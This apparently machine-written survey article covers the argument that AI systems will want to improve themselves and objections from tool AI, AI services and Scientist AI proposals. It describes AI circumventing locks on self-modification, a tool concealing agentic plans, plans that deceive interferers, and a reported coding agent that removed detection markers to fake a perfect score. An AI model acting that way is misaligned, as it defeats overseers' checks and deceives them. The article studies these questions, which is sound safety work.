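# Tool AI, AI services and simulators: objections to the claim that AI systems will want to improve themselves

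## The 2008 argument that AI systems will want to improve themselves

The self-improvement drive is a predicted tendency of goal-directed AI systems to make themselves more capable without being asked, because greater capability would help them achieve their goals. The prediction matters for AI safety because a system that rewrites itself may become something its builders never tested. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), contains the best-known argument for it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, contains the plainest version of the argument.

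Omohundro meant the argument to cover sufficiently advanced AI of any design. Critics have answered that advanced AI need not be the kind of system it describes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 and 2012 that AI could remain a tool. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, described general AI as a large collection of services. From 2022 some researchers came to see language models, which predict how a text continues, as simulators. Whether any of these answers succeeds depends on what Omohundro assumed.

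### Why a goal would lead to self-improvement

Omohundro's talk defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. Karnofsky later singled out this definition for criticism. It covers systems with any goal, whether engineers built them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Omohundro's running example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess, chosen because it sounds harmless. Later writers would call this robot an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome.

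Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. Most actions help once, but a more efficient algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards, which is why Omohundro said it brings "better performance forever". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, made the same point in economic terms. The system spends resources once to discover and install an improvement, then benefits for the rest of its life, so it gains more the earlier it starts. The chess robot therefore has a reason to work on its search algorithms before it plays many games. Better algorithms are an instrumental goal, something the robot pursues because it helps with another goal, even though nobody programmed it to want them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional: if your goal is good chess, and improving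 your algorithms would make you play better, then you should try to improve them.

The permanence of self-modification also makes it risky for the system. If a change slightly altered its goal, the system would behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concluded that these systems would study themselves closely and work out precisely what their goals were before changing their own code.

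Omohundro thought that locking away a system's code would not stop it from modifying itself, because a system whose goals favour a modification will treat the lock as a problem to solve. He also thought it would not help to give the system an aversion to rewriting itself, since it might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify only that. He called trying to block every such workaround hopeless and advised designers to accept self-improvement and concentrate on what the systems would want.

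That advice is in slight tension with his definition of drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which allows that designers could counteract them. The two positions are consistent if the countermeasure has to be part of the system's goals. A system with an aversion to editing one particular file could still look for other ways to become more capable, but a system that wanted to stay as it was would have no use for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most people file tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's claim requires only that AI systems have the same kind of reason to improve themselves.

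### How far ahead the goal has to reach

A one-time sacrifice for a lasting improvement is worthwhile only if the system runs long enough to benefit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a system does one task a day for T days. It can stop work for 20 days to make a change that leaves it 10% faster for the remaining days. It completes T tasks if it never stops, and 1.1 × (T − 20) if it makes the change first.

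With T = 1,000, the change increases the number of tasks the system completes from 1,000 to 1,078. With T = 100, it reduces the number from 100 to 88, so a system whose only goal was to complete as many tasks as possible would not make the change. The two totals are equal when 1.1 × (T − 20) = T, which gives T = 220. The same software with the same goal-seeking character has a reason to improve itself when T is above 220 and a reason not to when T is below 220.

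The break-even point depends on how long the change takes. If the 10% gain took a single day to make, break-even would fall to 11 days, so the change would be worthwhile even on quite short jobs. The break-even point also depends on how much the system values later days compared with earlier ones. Suppose the system has no end date but values each day's task half a percent less than the previous day's. Its whole future is then worth 200 of today's tasks if it keeps working and about 199 if it stops for 20 days to make the change, so it would narrowly decline the change despite having unlimited time.

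A goal limited in amount can still be open-ended in time and effort. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, since each check slightly raises the probability that there really are 32, and it could keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Drexler later stressed limits on time and effort when he described the bounded tasks of AI services.

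### From removing inconsistencies to a single utility function

Omohundro had a further claim, about what a self-improving system turns into. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that such systems converge on one architecture, taken from the economics of John von Neumann. At its centre is a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Where outcomes are uncertain, the system multiplies each score by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total:

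EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability the system gives to each state, and U(a, s) is the score of the outcome of taking that action in that state. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) gives the example of a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £4, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3.

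Omohundro argued that a system would end up behaving like this even if nobody built it that way, because any other pattern of choice leaves it open to losing resources with no gain by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, the traveller drives to New York, then Memphis, then back to Chicago, preferring each city to the last but ending up where they started with less fuel. Anyone selling tickets could collect a fare on each leg until the traveller's money ran out. No utility function fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher score than the one before it, all the way around the loop.

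Markets and natural selection gradually remove such flaws, but only when a competitor is currently exploiting them. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect its own structure would try to fix every flaw that anyone might ever exploit, as long as the repair did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would act as a perfectly rational economic agent with one utility function, which it would then protect against change.

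This part of the argument has worn less well. Getting rid of cycles does not yet produce a utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the mathematical result behind the claim, has four conditions:

- completeness: the agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them;
- transitivity: the rankings line up without loops;
- independence: a preference between two options survives when each comes with the same chance of some third thing;
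- continuity: no outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every gamble on it, however good the odds.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that Omohundro ignored both completeness and continuity in his 2007 proof. Completeness is a substantial demand, because someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Such a person is not indifferent, since an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar. An agent with gaps like this in its preferences could in principle make a series of trades that leaves it with something worse, but Thornley points out that it could adopt a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under some assumptions about foresight, this policy protects the agent without ever requiring it to act against its preferences,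 and the agent still has no utility function.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does work when the aim is only to predict behaviour. He thinks the argument for continuity fails, because nobody has shown that violating continuity guarantees a loss. He also doubts that the pressure to be unexploitable is as strong as Omohundro supposed. Companies compete hard, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce loops like the traveller's, and the companies seem to survive. He thinks the need to avoid exploitation may move advanced AI only part of the way towards maximising expected utility.

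Even a correct theorem would not show that a system would want to repair itself. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues argue that a system that loses only small amounts in practice has little reason to rebuild itself. They add that a system that does not fully understand its own values might judge the conversion dangerous, because it could permanently lose any value it failed to write into its utility function. They consider Omohundro's weaker claim, that a generic AI could develop these drives, nearly certain. But they think his stronger claim, that it very likely would, rests on assumptions his paper does not support.

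The traveller story also assumes that the traveller has preferences about where to be, and the loop is a defect only in light of them. A system with no preferences about outcomes has no standard by which it loses anything, so the argument gives it no reason to change. Later mathematical work kept this assumption. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proved that under fairly general conditions an agent will gather resources even from parts of the world it does not care about, but the agent in the proof has a utility function from the start and by definition takes the best available strategy. The proof supports Omohundro's account of what a maximiser would do, but it does not establish which systems are maximisers. As Bales notes, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Because such a description is always available, it does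 not help predict what a system will do. For example, a program that never changes its own code maximises a function that ranks leaving the code alone highest.

The criticism weakens the expectation that AI systems will turn themselves into single-minded maximisers whatever their initial design, but it leaves the argument for self-improvement intact. A chess robot with messy, incomplete preferences has the same reason to speed up its search if it still wants to win many games.

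### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's 2012 version is more careful. He expected many types of agent to pursue cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal, but he allowed that an agent might want no more intelligence, or even less, if it had reliable expert advice or if intelligence used up resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. He said that a rational agent would value enhancement very highly only in the special case where its goals are more or less unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to shape the future as it likes.

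With those qualifications in place, the prediction that an AI system will set about improving itself unasked rests on five premises:

- The system has goals.
- It acts on them itself and does not just advise someone who acts.
- It cares about a future distant enough to repay the cost of the change.
- It is one unified thing, so that whatever bears the cost of an improvement shares a goal with whatever benefits.
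- It can change itself, or build something that does the job in its place.

Whether AI systems could modify themselves was once seriously doubted, but it is much less so now. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces the technical dispute back to 2007 and cites recent work on language models that evaluate their own output as evidence that self-improvement is increasingly feasible. Later disputes have mostly been about the other four premises. Karnofsky denies that an advanced system must act on its own conclusions, Drexler denies that it must be one unified system with a distant goal, and proponents of the simulator view deny that a language model has goals of its own.

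## Tool AI: the objection of 2011–2012 and the case that tools become agents

As a reviewer of charities, Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. The institute was a nonprofit whose researchers wanted to make advanced AI "Friendly", meaning reliably benevolent. In one part of the critique, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of overlooking a simpler and safer kind of AI.

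### Reporting an action or carrying it out

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to this behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but the software has no drive to maximise that function, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

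He then described two sets of instructions that begin in the same way. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D:

A* = argmax E[P | A, D]

Here E[P | A, D] is the program's expected value of P if someone takes action A. An agent then carries out A*, while a tool describes A* to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. Programmers can choose which second step to write if they can separate it from the calculation, as Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

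Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from the "oracle AI" that the institute's researchers already discussed. They usually imagined an oracle as a hostile agent locked in a box, or as an agent with a utility function that made it want to answer helpfully. Both have goals, so Omohundro's argument applies to both. An oracle that wanted to give the best possible answers would have a reason to acquire more computing power. The argument does not apply to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because such a tool has no wants.

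He also complained that Omohundro's paper took goals for granted: "the premise I'm disputing seems embedded in its very definition of AI". The complaint is fair, because although Omohundro could define AI that way, his conclusion then covers only goal-directed systems, and he still needed a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed.

Many people had told Karnofsky that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. He argued that developers could choose when to start improving a tool and have the process stop after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of ability, leaving them with a better tool. He also thought that software capable of such self-improvement would already be a powerful general tool, so its owners could use it before it had improved itself at all.

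### Tallinn's master program

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who defended the institute's work. Their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) began with a phone call and continued by email for about six weeks. Karnofsky started from the example of arithmetic, where computers overtook people almost overnight once programmers had implemented known procedures on fast hardware. No computer had to rewrite its own code. He thought computers might overtake people at prediction in the same way.

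Tallinn called such a predictor an oracle and saw three possible scenarios:

1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then not really more powerful than its creators, and no sudden takeoff follows.
2. It can predict the effects and makes the changes, becoming more powerful each time.
3. It could work out improvements but does not make them, either because it lacks the drive or because something prevents it.

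Tallinn considered the third scenario unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to the oracle. The program would repeatedly query the oracle for the best next action and carry it out. It might query for improvements to the oracle's code and install them, which would lead back to the second scenario. Or it might keep querying for data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

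The oxygen example is more troubling for Karnofsky, because its author never requests self-improvement. Suppose the oracle scores possible actions, including changes to its own code, by their effects over several years. A better predictor would help with every later query, so improving the predictor could easily score highest, and the master program would carry it out. The combined system would then have the self-improvement drive although neither part had it alone. If the master program stopped after ten queries, an improvement would have much less time to make up for the resources it used.

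Karnofsky agreed that the oracle would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power. He pointed out that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two, and he called connecting them "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn asked whether adding a main loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely".

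He also doubted that owners would ask for self-improvement first. A tool that could write a better general intelligence could probably already design medicines or superweapons, and owners would want those right away. An unscrupulous owner who did want a better tool would modify the prediction function, check whether the tool now produced a fast and reliable enough plan, and stop when it did. This owner would not want to let the system modify itself beyond recognition.

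Tallinn argued that competition would put rival groups under pressure to improve their tools' predictions and to cut the time the tools spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed, but thought this mattered little because the first reckless owner would probably win with or without self-modification.

Near the end, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn gave that combination less than a 10% chance because it had so many conditions, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought their remaining differences were more about philosophy and how people would use such a system than about computer science.

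### Planning and explaining as optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought there were technical problems too. Karnofsky had outlined to Tallinn a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that even Google Maps cannot check every route. It needs a search method that skips most of them, and the route it finds depends on the method.

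Harder problems require new methods. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky argued that a tool able to beat human planners at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, and that running the human method of prediction on faster hardware would not be enough.

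Explaining a plan is also a kind of optimisation. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of move sequences, too many for a person to follow. If the designers require plans that people can understand, the program has to select explanations by their predicted effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The program gives that answer because its scoring rule favours it, without any aim of harming the patient.

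Karnofsky responded in a comment with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures that do not maximise anything. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means.

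Yudkowsky replied that AIXI would not work this way. Its formula scores sensory inputs and cannot express a goal about the outside world, and its plans are motor outputs with no readable content. Every plan also has too many effects to list, so the program would need to pick out the ones people care about. Otherwise it might recommend a way to free up computer storage without listing, among the plan's effects, that everyone's music would be overwritten.

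Karnofsky was unpersuaded. He could not follow Google Maps' calculations either, but its route map made its predictions easy to understand, and software developers had solved that kind of problem many times. Yudkowsky thought the analogy too weak to support a forecast about general AI. He had a stronger case about existing software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval, whereas Karnofsky had told Tallinn that software nearly always makes suggestions to people.

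Yudkowsky's reply is a stronger argument against assuming that tools are safe than it is for a self-improvement drive. A program can search very hard for the answer to one question without having the goal of answering the next one well. He noted that people had solved the Rubik's Cube problem without modifying themselves, and he thought a smarter-than-human oracle that does not improve itself was unlikely but possible.

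Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, connected planning to self-improvement more directly. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is itself an unusually good resource, since it is smart and could improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. The conversion could be a side effect, or the plan could involve people consulting the tool often and always following its advice.

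A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits its planning, but not what the plan can propose. How much this matters depends on the question. If a user asked for a route across town, a proposal to turn the tool into an agent wouldn't help, because the trip would be over before the conversion was useful. The same proposal could score well if the user asked how to eliminate malaria within 30 years. The user could still refuse it, unless the summary left out the conversion. Armstrong suggested that a tool might deliberately conceal it, but that would require the tool to have preferences of its own, which Karnofsky's tool lacks.

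### Gwern's case that agents will win

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn tools into agents whatever the tools recommended, because agents are worth more economically and the freedom to act also makes a system more intelligent.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose human review takes a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, and the AI's part becomes k times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

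S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As k grows without limit, S approaches 1/h. If review takes half the time, even a perfect, instantaneous AI can at most double the speed. If it takes a tenth of the time, the limit is a tenfold speedup.

The pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the AI improves. If a machine spends five minutes on a decision and a person then spends five minutes reviewing it, making the machine ten times faster cuts the total from ten minutes to five and a half, and the person then accounts for 91% of the time. Firms can get around this bottleneck by hiring more reviewers when decisions are independent, or by checking only a sample. Neither works when each step has to wait for approval of the one before, as in an improvement process where a person inspects every new version.

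Human review can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves the software suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

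Gwern's argument about intelligence is that systems learn more when they choose their own data and computation. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". The program needs on the order of a thousand randomly placed examples to get within about 0.001 of that point. If it can choose the examples, it needs about ten, because each one can halve the remaining interval. Gwern found similar gains in networks that decide which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which examples to train on, and in programs that design other networks. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those games.

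Many of these choices are "actions" only in a loose sense, since a network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph is not trying to change anything in the world. AlphaGo needed trial and error in training, but the finished program could display a recommended move and leave a person to play it. The argument is stronger where the data has to come from the physical world. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip an object, so the system has to try its best movement, learn from the result and try again.

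Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except communicating, so the set of possible agents includes every tool, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledged that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. But developers get whichever agent their training produces, and it may act when it should not. Similarly, the best treasurer would do at least as well without needing a second signature to transfer money, but companies still require one because they cannot be sure which treasurer they have hired.

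Gwern's essay makes a good case that people will build agents, though Drexler later argued that narrow, tool-like AI will prevail economically despite the benefits of agency. Even if people do build agents, those agents may not want to improve themselves. A high-frequency trading program buys and sells without approval but does not try to redesign itself. When a program searches for better network designs, engineers have started the search and chosen what it optimises, so it can speed up AI progress without any system seeking its own improvement. Competition leads to self-improving agents mainly when customers want agents that pursue long projects with little supervision and can modify their own software.

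### Scientist AI

The best-developed current version of Karnofsky's proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would help researchers and act as a guardrail against dangerous agents. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with nearly $30 million in initial funding according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped to found.

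Karnofsky imagined programmers writing the calculation themselves and leaving out the instruction to act. A modern neural network instead learns its calculation during training, so it could develop a goal that no programmer put there. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this could happen. A model trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to influence people.

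Their design addresses each one. It relabels most of the training text to avoid imitation, so that "X" becomes "this author claimed X". The predictor then has to estimate whether X is true as part of explaining why the author wrote it. The design avoids rewarding influence through "consequence-invariant" training, which never selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecast.

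Bengio and colleagues also consider an objection similar to Omohundro's, that accurate prediction is itself a goal, so a capable predictor might seek resources or try to make the world easier to predict. They reply that training uses a fixed set of data and does not reward the predictor for changing the world. If developers later record the effects of a prediction, those records can only become data for a future training run.

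A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the probability of that:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because the harms it considers would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. It argues that C is small because training never rewards such a pattern. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements, and the theorem gives little assurance if either number is large.

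The work remains mostly theoretical. The paper specifies what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes experiments that would test the assumptions. In one experiment reported on LawZero's research page, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect and locate artificial disturbances in their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This raises the possibility that a model could tell when it is being trained.

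Bengio has also accepted much of the economic argument for agents. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he acknowledged that people want agents with goals and are building them, and said that a non-agentic predictor could improve the guardrails around them in the short term. An automatic guardrail would also reduce the delay Gwern describes, because an agent would not have to wait for a person to approve each action.

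The safety argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, and LawZero describes building such agents as a direction of its current research. Tallinn's master program would be one of them. Software that asked the predictor how to reach a long-term goal and carried out its answers could restore the reason to self-improve, even if the predictor itself had no goals. The proposed guardrail would block a self-modification only if it predicted that the change was too likely to cause a harm it was set to check for.

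## AI as a collection of services: Drexler's 2019 report and AI research since

Karnofsky and Bengio each described a single advanced system that leaves action to people. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI would be a single system. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

Drexler accepted recursive improvement, meaning AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, and saw no obvious limit to its pace. He reasoned that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. These tasks are loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. Automating one task can speed up work on the others without any system improving itself.

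He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a service as completing a bounded task with limited resources and in limited time. The collection amounts to general AI because it includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and nobody has built any. One service collects the staff's requirements, another proposes designs, others build and train the scheduler, and still others try to make it fail before release. The finished scheduler contains none of these development services and cannot redesign itself.

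### How AI could improve without improving itself

Drexler pointed out that software can gain an ability without changing itself. A program that trains a translation system can be exactly the same program afterwards. It seems natural to assume that gaining an ability means changing oneself because people change their own brains when they learn to program.

His example was self-driving cars. The cars send their driving data to the manufacturer, which trains a new version of the software and installs it in the whole fleet. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, so a car that learned only from its own trips would fall behind. The manufacturer can also test the new version before anyone relies on it, which would be much harder if each car rewrote its own software on the road.

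This removes the need for self-modification, but an agent with a long-term goal might still have a motive for improvement, because it could pursue that goal by building a better successor without changing its own code. Drexler therefore also needed to show that the services doing the research would have no such goal.

Drexler also argued against the usual story of a runaway AI, in which a system becomes very good at AI development and uses that skill to become good at everything else, including seizing power. The system's developers, he argued, would already have worked with weaker versions and would know how to apply them to particular research tasks. They would have little reason to put the whole development process inside one opaque agent when they could use the same abilities to speed up their existing research. Karnofsky had similarly told Tallinn that the owners of a powerful tool would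 use it before it improved itself. On this account, services of comparable ability would already exist by the time anyone could build a self-improving agent, so the agent would add little.

### Short tasks and conflicting goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite it to explain how a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but Drexler noticed that it also allows such a system to have a very small one. Google's translation software had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and a far more intelligent translator would have no more use for extra computers next year. Improving itself would only delay the translation, as with the job that ends before its break-even date.

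Training can reinforce this, because developers who select for accurate, efficient translation also select against systems that use computing power for anything else. Making a better translator is a separate task with its own budget and deadline, and so is improving the service that makes translators. Services can improve one another in a loop while each completes a limited task.

A short task can still produce a long-term plan. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the report with Shah, asked what would happen if someone told a planning service to cure cancer. The service might finish its work in an hour and return a plan that involved deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan rather than in the service, which he thought would make them easier to find and fix, though he couldn't fully explain why. Dai was imagining that someone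 had removed the human reviewer and fed the plans directly to a machine, which amounts to Tallinn's master program.

Drexler also denied that a collection of services would behave like one agent with one utility function. A single translation system satisfies the conditions for having a utility function almost trivially, because an isolated choice cannot reveal inconsistent preferences. But there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and game theory contains many cases in which rational agents reach an outcome even though all of them would prefer another.

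Developers may want their services to conflict. They could score one service on the aircraft designs it proposes and another on the faults it finds in them. A client can then consult the critic without going through the designer, but not if both are really one agent.

Dividing AI into separate services limits Omohundro's argument that systems will repair any inconsistency that costs them resources. If two services in a company work against each other, the company loses money, but neither service is necessarily worse off by its own standards. Only the owners have a reason to fix the problem, so any improvement would be their project.

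### What Drexler conceded

Drexler expected a collection of services as a whole to drift towards the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted for single agents. Developers scrap software that disrupts its own operation, so the software that remains tends to preserve itself. Competition rewards better algorithms and hardware, and services that earn money get more resources. He called these tendencies "tropisms", a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He noted that the world economy already has all of them, and it would be a mistake to think an economy has a will.

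For someone worried only about the speed of AI progress, a tropism toward improvement may be as bad as a drive, but the difference matters more for control. Omohundro warned that an agent prevented from rewriting itself would look for a way around the restriction. A market has no central planner to do this, although individual companies may look for ways around a regulation.

Drexler also conceded that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that services might combine into something agent-like that nobody intended. He wanted researchers to study when this happens, and he thought developers would learn to avoid the arrangements that caused trouble. They could plausibly learn this from failures that show up early and do limited damage.

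Drexler's most important concession was that someone would probably build a general, autonomous agent "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to. Services that can build almost anything can also build a dangerous agent. He considered agents told to make as much money as possible especially difficult. Such an agent, with access to the internet, might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to bring the price down. Gwern's economic argument suggests that owners would be tempted to build such agents even if society gained nothing from them.

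Drexler hoped that by then the world would have superintelligent security services to contain such agents. Dai asked why there would be time to prepare, since as soon as the available services were good enough, anyone could assemble an agent from them or hire them to design one. Shah thought a delay was possible because the training methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how to make them plan much further ahead. But he agreed that Drexler's case was too weak to convince everyone. Dai's objection is serious because the proposed defence depends on a delay that Drexler gave little reason to expect.

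### One general model instead of many narrow ones

Shah also had a reservation about performance, because he thought a single general agent would outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, one network trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had assembled from specialised parts. He still expected services to come first, since structured systems take less computing power.

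A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Such models became known as foundation models because developers train one at great expense and then adapt it cheaply to many uses. Critics later said that the report had missed this possibility, and one of them illustrated it with invented prices. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating *n* tasks is then

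Separate systems: 1,000 × n

One adapted model: 999 + n

The first task costs $1 trillion either way. A hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. On these assumptions, automation would reach many tasks in quick succession instead of spreading slowly from the cheapest to the most expensive. A few companies would supply most of the underlying models, and a flaw in one model could appear in thousands of products. The same critic still expected some specialisation, because a small model trained for one job is cheaper to run.

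Copies of one foundation model share their training, and some participants in the later debate argued that this makes them more like a single agent than an economy of competing services. Others replied that copies working on unrelated assignments were not coordinating towards any common end. This matters for the self-improvement drive because a copy that shared a long-term goal with its successors would have a reason to make them more capable, even if that set back its own assignment. Shared training would not give that reason to a copy whose only goal was to finish its assignment.

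When Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, he thought its abstract account of AI development had held up well, but he acknowledged that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He now thought that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can give a general model a narrow role through further training or instructions.

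He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his earlier argument that putting every ability into one agent would be needlessly complicated, though he did not think they defeated it. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed. He still saw no good reason to build powerful unitary agents, but he thought people probably would build them.

### Directed improvement in practice

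Two systems from 2025 test Drexler's distinction between improving AI and improving oneself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The models propose edits, and the surrounding software runs and scores each new version, then saves the promising ones as starting points for further edits.

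AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so Gemini had helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, but only slightly. Engineers had chosen the problem and how to score solutions, and AlphaEvolve did not modify itself.

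The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to Omohundro's chess robot. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, started with a coding agent made of a fixed language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tasks and executes its output. The agent could edit the scaffold's code, including the code it used for making edits. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it change its own code in response to earlier failures, and tested the new version on programming problems. It added working versions to the archive, so later rounds could build on versions other than the best one so far.

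After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions.

This is literally self-improvement, but it is not evidence of a self-improvement drive. The researchers told the agents to modify themselves, chose the tests, and did not let the agents change the selection procedure. An agent with such a drive would try to improve itself even when assigned a different task, and might continue after its developers told it to stop. Directed improvement can still go wrong. When the researchers asked for a fix for agents falsely claiming to have run tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect those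 claims. An exploitable scoring rule was enough to produce this behavior, without any long-term goal.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

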